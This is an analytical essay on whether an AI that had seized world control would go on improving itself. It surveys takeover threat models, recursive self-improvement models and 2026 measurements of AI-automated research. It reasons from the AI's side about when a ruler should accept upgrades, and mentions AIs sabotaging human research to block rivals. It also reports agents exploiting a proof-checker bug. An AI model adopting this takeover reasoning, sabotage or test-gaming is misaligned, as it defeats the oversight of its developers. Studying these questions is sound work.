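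Caution may also fail to prevent self-improvement while there are rivals, because AIs that missed the risk, or didn't care whether their goals changed, would improve first and overtake the cautious ones. Salib thinks AIs might prevent this by cooperating, since they could show one another their code and there might be only a few of them at first. They might even sabotage human research by adding bugs or corrupting data, partly because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Stopping self-improvement in these ways would take considerable power over their developers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively…* observes that if AIs become able to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it.

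The post suggests that an AI able to improve itself without losing its goals would have to understand so much that it could already take over the world. Another commenter agrees and expects the takeover to come first, as it does in Sable's story. Safe self-improvement and takeover require different abilities, so an AI might understand its own mind very well and still be very bad at politics or war. But if the commenter is right, an AI would come to power without knowing how to preserve its goals through a major upgrade.

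### What changes after a takeover

No developer could force a ruling AI to improve, and it could stop anyone else from building something smarter. Salib's argument is therefore more convincing for a ruling AI than for the AIs he had in mind, which have owners and competitors. Some improvements would become easier, though, because a ruling AI wouldn't have to hide its semiconductor factories.

Bostrom considers why a superintelligent singleton might choose not to develop a technology, and his reasons also apply to a less capable singleton. It might have no use for the technology, or developing it might take too many resources. Its values or an earlier commitment might forbid it. If the singleton wasn't certain of remaining stable, it might avoid anything that would make rebellion easier. That could include a smarter AI, which would be a very dangerous rebel if its goals were slightly different.

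A ruling AI would still have reasons to improve, because a large asteroid or a supervolcano could destroy much of what it controlled. To protect itself, it might need better telescopes, rockets and backup systems, most of which would be improvements to its tools.

Internal failure is harder to deal with. Copies of the AI could stop cooperating, or an error could spread through all of them. Turchin and Denkenberger think even a mature AI might halt because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem, although they consider this unlikely. Bostrom notes that a singleton has no neighbours whose inventions might reach it, so it would have to find its own solutions.

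A ruling AI could safely leave some of its flaws alone. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for all its weaknesses, including those that no competitor is exploiting. If it preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it could waste all its resources travelling in circles even if it had no opponents. A clever bookmaker could use an agent's inconsistent beliefs about probability to take its money, but Bostrom thinks an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker has little to lose. A ruling AI would therefore have good reason to fix the circular preference, but perhaps not the inconsistent beliefs.

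How much an AI would gain from improving itself also depends on its goals. Bostrom describes an AI that wants exactly 32 paper clips. Once it had made them, it could go on checking forever for mistakes. Each check would be worth less than the last, so even a small risk from an upgrade would soon outweigh the benefit. An AI that wanted as many paper clips as possible would have far more to gain, since it could use the resources of other star systems. Bostrom expects an agent with such open-ended goals to place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if it had a chance to become the first superintelligence. A ruler that expected to last millions of years would also have plenty of time to benefit from each improvement.

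An AI might want to change its goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. This makes much less sense for a ruler with nobody to bargain with. But an AI might also have the goal of becoming more compassionate, or discard a part of its goals that took up a lot of storage and almost never affected its decisions. It would then have less reason to resist those particular changes.

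### When an upgrade is worth the risk

Let s be the chance that an AI's goals will have lasting success if it stays as it is, and b the chance after an upgrade that preserves its goals. Let p be the chance that the upgrade does preserve them. If success is impossible once the goals have changed, upgrading pays only when:

p × b > s, or p > s / b

With some invented figures, the AI's position makes a large difference:

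| | Chance without the upgrade | Chance if the upgrade preserves its goals | Preservation must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Young AI in danger** | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| **Insecure ruler** | 60% | 95% | 63% |
| **Secure ruler** | 90% | 95% | 95% |

An AI that does not yet hold power should accept an upgrade that would probably change its goals, because it will probably fail without one. Once its rule is secure, it should refuse unless it is almost certain that its goals will survive, because it has eliminated the rivals that made the risk worth taking.

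The rule is too strict if a changed version of the AI would still do some of what the old one wanted. Suppose the old goals would have a 30% chance of success even if the upgrade failed to preserve them. The insecure ruler would then need only a 46% chance that the upgrade preserves its goals, but the secure ruler would still need 92%.

Becoming superintelligent might take many upgrades, and the total risk grows with each one. If an AI needs ten, and each independently has a 95% chance of preserving its goals, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even if the ten together raise the insecure ruler's chance of success from 60% to 95%, they aren't worth the risk. To be worth it, each would need about a 95.5% chance of preserving the AI's goals, or 99.5% for the secure ruler.

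A ruler can also wait to upgrade. Suppose upgrading now would give an insecure ruler a 70% chance of preserving its goals and a 66.5% chance of success overall. If ten years of research would raise the chance of preservation to 95%, upgrading then would raise the overall chance to about 90%. Even with a 1% risk of losing everything in each of those years, the overall chance would still be about 82%.

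### Whether a ruling AI could stay as it is

A ruling AI might be able to achieve very ambitious goals without first becoming superintelligent. One way to think about this is Bostrom's "wise-singleton sustainability threshold." According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to existential risks, here meaning disasters that could permanently ruin the singleton's future. The singleton must also be internally coordinated and have no opponents.

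The definition doesn't require superintelligence. An AI only as good at engineering as people might need thousands of years to develop starships, but it could spend that long on them if it had no enemies and avoided disasters. It might still fall below the threshold if it relied on people for work it couldn't do itself. If its human workforce shrank before it had robots to replace them, it could lose the ability to make chips, and then everything that depended on chips. An AI in this position couldn't safely stay as it was, although better robots might be enough to save it.

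Being capable enough to take power doesn't make an AI wise. An AI that had won through hacking and persuasion might judge long-term risks poorly, and might upgrade itself too early or neglect a threat until it was too late.

A wise singleton above the threshold could safely remain short of superintelligence for a very long time. But the threshold concerns what a singleton could eventually achieve, and that includes making itself smarter. A singleton patient enough to postpone a dangerous upgrade would also have time to make it safe. It would stay below superintelligence permanently only if more intelligence would hardly serve its goals, or if it found that no amount of research could make an upgrade safe enough.

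An AI with modest goals could therefore stay at the intermediate stage indefinitely. One with open-ended goals would more likely pause there for a long time, until it could check that a smarter version shared its goals. Nobody knows how hard that check would be, and Sable's three years are fictional.

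## How repeated self-improvement works and when it sustains itself

An AI that judged an upgrade worth the risk would still have to produce it, and it might need dozens of upgrades to become superintelligent. Its success would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next. A small lead over the best humans could grow into an enormous one if improvements made further improvements easier. If each made the next much harder, the AI might control the world but almost stop improving before it became superintelligent.

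### From Good's machine to a chain of designers

I. J. Good (1962) described an early version of the process. He imagined that engineers first build a machine with a small lizard's latent intelligence, then spend many times as much on one with a baby's, and then a little more on one that matches the baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected science to then develop explosively.

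Good's better-known argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that some writers date to 1965 and others to 1966. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than they can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

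But a machine that designs better machines than people do might still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers argues that it could if people designed it, because a better designer than people could improve on anything people can design, including itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor, and to the successor's successor.

Repeated self-improvement works only if the machine is a better designer than whoever built it. Thousands of people build today's most advanced AI systems, so being slightly cleverer than any one of them might not be enough.

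Chalmers states the argument more formally. AI₁ is the first AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later AI comes from the one before and is at least δ more intelligent than its creator. He then reasons:

1. If there is an AI more intelligent than every human, there is an AI₁.
2. If any AI in the series exists, it will create the next one, unless something stops it from using its abilities.
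3. If the series goes on, it will eventually include a superintelligence.
4. So if there is an AI more intelligent than every human, there will eventually be a superintelligence, unless something stops the process.

A war, a shortage of resources or a lack of motivation could stop repeated self-improvement. Apart from these obstacles, the argument depends mainly on the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. If a superintelligence has to be 100 times as intelligent as a human, and each AI creates one 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation would be the first superintelligence.

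If the thesis fails, the series could continue forever without getting anywhere near that level. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The AI would never become more than about 21% more intelligent than it was at the start. If the gains shrank more slowly, as in 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, its intelligence would have no upper limit, but a hundredfold improvement would take more than 10¹⁹ generations.

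Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing as important. But Turing was working in a new field with much left to discover, so we can't tell from his success whether the same extra ability would achieve as much after fifty generations of improvement. Chalmers points out, however, that the argument only needs the thesis to hold for one type of system, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

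He also offers a version that avoids a single scale of intelligence, which would help answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that no such scale exists. One ability, such as programming, only needs to increase an AI's capacity to create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities will improve too if they correlate with programming, or if better programmers can build systems that have them. However, an AI that took over the world through persuasion might be a poor programmer, and its skill at persuasion might do little to start the process.

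A speed explosion like the one Sotala describes could shorten each generation. In Chalmers's example, machines double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. If physics allowed it, they would double it infinitely many times within four years. Shorter generations wouldn't make shrinking gains add up to more, and infinitely many generations could still produce a total improvement of only 21%. But Chalmers thinks that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

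### Effort and difficulty

Chalmers's argument counts generations and says little about how long each one takes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of the process with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into making the AI more intelligent, by people or by the AI itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve, so the same effort produces a smaller gain when recalcitrance is high.

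Suppose the AI does all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two cancel out and the AI gains the same amount every year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows. If recalcitrance falls, because each discovery makes others easier, growth is faster than exponential.

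Bostrom's relation is close to a definition, since recalcitrance is just the effort needed for each unit of improvement. We can't use it to predict which of these outcomes will occur, but it separates a takeover's possible effect on optimisation power from its possible effect on recalcitrance. A ruling AI might gain optimisation power by putting every laboratory on Earth to work, or lose it if its human researchers died or refused to help. Neither change would make the underlying scientific problems easier.

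### What an AI could improve

Genewein and colleagues describe three channels for repeated improvement and compare them with the ways humans became more capable. The most familiar, which they compare to genetic evolution, is better code and designs, including new training methods, chips, manufacturing processes and robot bodies. Human genes change very slowly, but an AI can edit its own code quickly and precisely, so this channel could matter much more for AI than it has for people in the past few thousand years.

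Another channel is reusable data, the equivalent of human culture. An AI can save proofs, software tools, simulations and records of its reasoning so that neither it nor its successors have to repeat the work. Developers can also train the next model on this data. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in this way at chess, shogi and Go, without changing its basic design. It searched through possible moves and found better ones than its neural network would have chosen alone. Training on the results improved the network's first guesses, which made the next search more effective. The method requires some way of selecting good results, because a model that trains repeatedly on its own unselected output can stop improving or even get worse.

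The remaining channel is division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days growing food, even with every physics book in the world. Specialisation saves resources, and a group of AIs could use the savings to add more members, which could specialise further. Genewein and colleagues don't know how much this would matter. Today's groups of AI agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and their gains tend to come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation.

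An AI that wanted to protect its goals might improve through stored knowledge and better organisation, since neither changes its design. But that design would limit what it could do with even the best data. A world-controlling AI that refused every redesign could therefore improve for some time and still reach a limit well below superintelligence.

### When gains produce further gains

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a more precise account of when the process sustains itself. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, models the whole system that develops AI, including its researchers, laboratories and computers. He measures its research ability with a number x, which is 0 today and 1 at the limit of what the current approach can achieve. The central formula is:

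R = χ × a / σ

- **a** is the research gain from better AI: how strongly an increase in x would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- **χ** is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- **σ** is the rate at which research gets harder as x increases.

R resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of new infections each infected person causes. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

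Suppose that a is 10, χ is 0.6, and σ = 2 / (1 − x), so that research becomes much harder near the limit. Since χ × a is 6, R is 6 / σ. If the basic research effort stays constant and improvements take effect immediately, the speed of progress in Burtsev's model is proportional to (1 − x)² × e^(6x). This gives:

| Research ability, x | σ | R | Speed, compared with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
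| 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.67 | 6 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

At x = 0.5, an improvement of 0.01 makes research about 6% more productive because the AI is better, but about 4% less productive because the easier discoveries are gone, for a net gain of about 2%. At x = 0.8, the same improvement still adds about 6%, but research becomes about 10% harder, so productivity falls by about 4%.

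Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 for illustration. With the figures in the table, the process stops amplifying itself at 0.67, between the two stages. The AI can still reach superintelligence, because progress slows but continues when R is below 1. At superintelligence, the AI is improving almost as fast as it was at AGI.

In Burtsev's own calculations, χ isn't fixed. It rises from 0.5 today to almost 1 by the AGI mark, as the system gets better at turning AI research into new models. He assumes that each improvement takes half a year to affect later research, and chooses the basic speed of research so that AGI would arrive after 24 years without any help from AI. His results for different values of a are below, with the range in which his formula puts R above 1:

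| Research gain, a | Range of x with R above 1 | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | None | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a = 3, R falls below 1 and the process stops amplifying itself long before AGI, but AGI still turns into superintelligence in 12 years instead of 72 because the system keeps the abilities it gained earlier. Even with a = 0.5, where R never comes near 1, the feedback shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence by about 19 years.

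Burtsev says that these are not forecasts, and that nobody has directly measured a, χ or the rate at which AI research gets harder. The capability level an AI has reached when the process stops amplifying itself also depends on where he places those levels on the scale of x. If superintelligence began at 0.6, an AI would reach it while its gains were still growing. Because σ rises without limit as x approaches 1, R must eventually fall below 1.

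A new scientific approach could raise the limit. Suppose an AI at x = 0.8 discovered one that raised it from 1 to 1.5. Then σ would fall from 10 to 2 / (1.5 − 0.8), or about 2.9, and R would jump from 0.6 to 2.1. The process would start amplifying itself again, although the AI would be no more capable than just before the discovery.

### A balance of rates, not a level of intelligence

According to Burtsev, self-amplification begins when the benefits of better AI outweigh the growing difficulty of research. It could begin well below human level if discoveries were still easy, or fail to begin even far above it. Burtsev's model therefore doesn't require the human level to be the critical threshold, an assumption that the computer scientist Toby Walsh questions in an objection reported by Everitt and colleagues. Chalmers also allows that a system well below human level could start the process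 if it could improve itself.

Taking over the world wouldn't start the process either, unless it changed this balance. In these terms, χ is close to zero until Sable understands its own workings, and then the process starts.

More researchers and computers would speed up progress, but in the basic version of the model they don't affect R. Rapid progress and measured speed-ups in AI research are therefore weak evidence of self-amplification. Even when R is above 1, the length of a development cycle limits how fast the effects can grow. If R is 1.5 and each cycle takes half a year, a small lead takes at least about ten months to double, no matter how much research the AI does, unless it shortens the cycle.

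A cautious ruler might instead lengthen the cycle. If it checked every new version for changed goals, it would take longer to use each improvement and reject some useful ones. In the worked example, R at x = 0.5 stays above 1 only if more than 40% of the potential gain survives these checks. A ruler that rejected two thirds of the gain would have an R of about 0.8, so its safety checks would leave it improving steadily, without an explosion.

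Before a takeover, several organisations might amplify one another's progress even if none could sustain the process alone. Suppose two similar laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements picked up from the other add 0.4. The total is 1.1, so gains grow as they pass back and forth. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share their results freely go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three that share very little, even though the open group puts in 20% less effort. A ruling AI could combine the work of every laboratory it captured, but if it destroyed them or drove their researchers away, it might lose the exchanges that had sustained its progress.

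### Improving software without new hardware

New chip factories take years to build, so much of the debate is about whether an AI could improve rapidly through software alone. According to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), this requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the quality of the software. If AIs do the research and this condition holds, better software provides more research effort on the same computers, and that effort improves the software by more than enough to repeat the process.

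Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a model that leads to the same type of condition. Let A be the quality of an AI's algorithms and L the amount of research labour. Leaving out constants, the rate of improvement is:

rate of change of A = A^φ × L^λ

The number λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The number φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to achieve than the last.

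Once AIs can replace human researchers completely, L grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms allow more copies to run on the same chips. The rate of change of A is then A^(φ+λ). Growth accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as:

λ / (1 − φ) > 1

This has the same structure as Burtsev's R. If x is the logarithm of A, λ takes the place of χ × a, and 1 − φ takes the place of σ. The main difference is that φ and λ are constant here, so a process that begins to amplify itself never stops doing so, whereas in Burtsev's model σ rises until the amplification stops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Burtsev cites, derives a closely related threshold.

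Over a limited range, A can grow a lot whether or not the condition is met. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If φ is 0.4, the ratio is 1.33, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If φ is 0.1, the ratio is 0.89, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before. A thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, would take roughly 6 years in the first case and 14 in the second. In either case, an AI that had ruled the world for a decade might be much better than when it started.

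### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume very rapid and sustained growth without enough evidence. Ideas usually become harder to find as a field develops, and enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as with the ratings of chess programs.

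There is good evidence that research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that training human researchers takes years, but an organisation could run 18 times as many artificial ones within hours by moving computers from other work. They also estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, an organisation could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months without moving computers from other work.

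This reply shows that AI could make up for one large increase in difficulty, but not that it could keep doing so. Much of the tenfold growth comes from people spending about 2.5 times as much on hardware each year as the year before. Without that, effective computing power would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take nearly two years.

The evidence from chess is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, the usual one for chess ratings, each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in that ratio. Everitt and colleagues report a similar objection from Walsh, that growth can look explosive on one scale and ordinary on another. Both skeptics and supporters of the intelligence explosion could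 therefore choose a scale that favors their view. It is safer to ask how long an AI would take to gain particular abilities.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against the claim that superintelligence would arrive very soon after human-level AI. An AI that securely controlled the world might have thousands of years to improve itself, so slow progress could still be enough. Diminishing returns would permanently keep it from superintelligence only if the total of its future gains were too small, as it is when each gain is half the one before.

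### Work that only people can do

Research tasks that still need people would also slow an AI down. Suppose AIs do 90% of the work in a research project instantly, but humans must do the other 10% at their usual speed. The project can then go at most ten times as fast, however many AIs there are. If AIs learn to do 90% of the remaining work, the limit rises to a hundred times the original speed.

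*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats gains in efficiency and capability separately. More efficient AI does more research with the same computing power, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Such tasks would be a serious bottleneck for a ruler with narrow abilities. It might have millions of copies and still depend on a few thousand human engineers for work that none of the copies could do.

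### Computing power for experiments

Computing power could become a bottleneck even if AIs did all the thinking, because testing new algorithms requires it. An AI with a million good ideas but enough computing power for only ten large experiments a month would have to leave most of its ideas untested. This limit could stop a software explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if research labour can't readily replace computing power, growth becomes explosive only if φ is greater than 1. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

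They tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, a company that can easily substitute one for the other should buy many more computers per researcher. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how strongly companies respond. A software explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1, because computing power and labour can then replace each other well enough, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computers eventually limits progress.

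Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 using the total amount of computing power for research, and −0.10 using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. An elasticity can't be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper over the period, while an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive.

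Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they estimated every company's research computing from a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. If that ratio changed a lot over time, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

An AI might get more out of each experiment by choosing experiments more carefully, or by using tests on small models to predict what would happen in large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the AI could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, the AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will behave from small tests.

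Unlike a company, a ruling AI could also take computers away from every other use, from banking to entertainment, and give them all to research. That would greatly increase the computing capacity available for research, but it could happen only once. After that, the AI would have to build more chips. Physical construction could limit what it could run even if its software kept improving. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, computing capacity is twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, but it becomes the limiting factor before superintelligence is reached.

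### Tests that take time

More computers wouldn't speed up every experiment, because some physical tests take a fixed time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, defines the agent's intelligence, β, as the probability that it deliberately picks the most productive hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If p is the share of hypotheses that are productive, the chance that its next test succeeds is:

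β + (1 − β) × p

With p = 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the more intelligent agent makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good hypotheses get rarer, but never exceeds nine times (0.9 / 0.1). Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to make every discovery with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital tests. Most of this gap comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one.

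The simulation probably understates what intelligence can do. Luuk's agents can only choose better hypotheses, whereas a real AI might design faster tests, run many at once, or replace some of them with calculations. But it would still have to wait for some results. Luuk accepts that progress could be much faster in purely digital fields, and much of AI research is digital.

An AI that controlled the world would not have to wait for anyone's permission, but its physical tests would take as long as before. In Luuk's digital simulations, making the agents wait for permission at certain points cut the advantage of a highly intelligent agent over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

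Genewein and colleagues discuss another reason physical tests may matter, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's AI systems learn mainly from concepts that humans have already formed. A model trained only on scientific writing from before Newton seems very unlikely to work out general relativity. An AI that needed completely new concepts might have to find them by observing the world and checking them against experiments, which would tie its progress to the speed of ordinary science. Large groups of AIs might still become superintelligent through numbers alone.

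### Judging work above human level

An AI can't build on its improvements unless it can tell which changes are improvements. People can compare its answers with their own while it is below human level, but above that level there may be nobody who can reliably recognise a better answer. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. In Burtsev's terms, poor evaluation would reduce χ, because good ideas would get lost among bad ones. The AI could even get worse if it kept adopting changes that only appeared to help.

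Capable AIs may also learn to pass a test without doing what it is supposed to measure. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick. Some tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. If a self-improving AI relied on a checker with a similar bug, it might appear to improve rapidly while its real abilities stayed the same.

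Automatic tests could help in mathematics, where programs can check proofs, and in games, where the rules determine who wins. Open-ended achievements, such as scientific progress, could also serve as tests. These are harder to fake, but useful results may be rare and slow. A secure ruler could wait years to find out whether a new version was really better, but testing dozens of versions would then take a very long time.

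## How far AI systems already speed up AI research

AI companies already use their AI systems to help build better ones, so the loop exists in some form. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much this helps. The companies mostly measured themselves, and outsiders can check very little of the results. The figures also capture parts of the research process much better than its overall pace.

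### Code that Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic thinks the true share may be higher because its method for tracing who wrote each line has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

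A share of lines doesn't measure speed, though. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now produces the same 100 with Claude writing 80 of them, Claude's share is 80% but output hasn't changed. Anthropic's typical engineer did merge eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity rather than quality. In October 2025, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce lots of code that is worth very little. The guess was about older models, but the reasoning still applies to any count of lines.

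Some of the new code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic got more reliable software, but it didn't save four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

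In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Running experiments and choosing them

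Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The 52-fold speed-up doesn't let anyone train a real model 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and considers it more informative to compare models with each other, or with a person, on the same code. But that comparison doesn't include how far a good engineer would get in a month.

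The task also suits an AI unusually well, because people have already chosen the goal and a program can check the result. In April 2026, Anthropic tried something more open-ended. It asked a group of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) to find out whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's performance alone, and 100% was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

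People had still picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The second limitation matters for self-improvement because a method that works only on small models does little for the next large one. The agents' enormous lead over the two researchers could therefore mean a much smaller contribution to Claude's successor.

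Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

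The person had done badly in all of these moments. In another 127, where the person's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be a good second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but the results don't suggest it should take over all the decisions.

Tests by outsiders have had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and people may be strict judges of someone else's attempt at their own question. But we would expect this result if agents were better at carrying out research than at deciding what would make it worth publishing.

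The problem remains with newer models. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. According to its *Our latest work*, none of them, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch studies AI rather than building it, so this is only indirect evidence about work inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

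### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track the share of AI research that AI performs. One is an "R&D Automation Index", which uses a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, an AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

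Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a piece of work at AL4. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its internal research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels of AI contribution. If Claude models tend to overstate what an AI contributed, the second model might not correct the first.

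A small improvement could also have produced the jump from 1% to 26% if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, so the jump doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. The index doesn't measure time saved either, and a person who supervises a task closely may need almost as long as one who does it. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations into the company to monitor figures like this one, which would at least allow someone else to check the grading.

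### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

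OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for each of its agents' tasks and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Over six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. A one-word correction counts the same as a complete change of plan, so it's hard to say how much help the agents needed. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and agents may do better or worse on those.

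In November, OpenAI published an update with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight. It varied greatly with the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian account of the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

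| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
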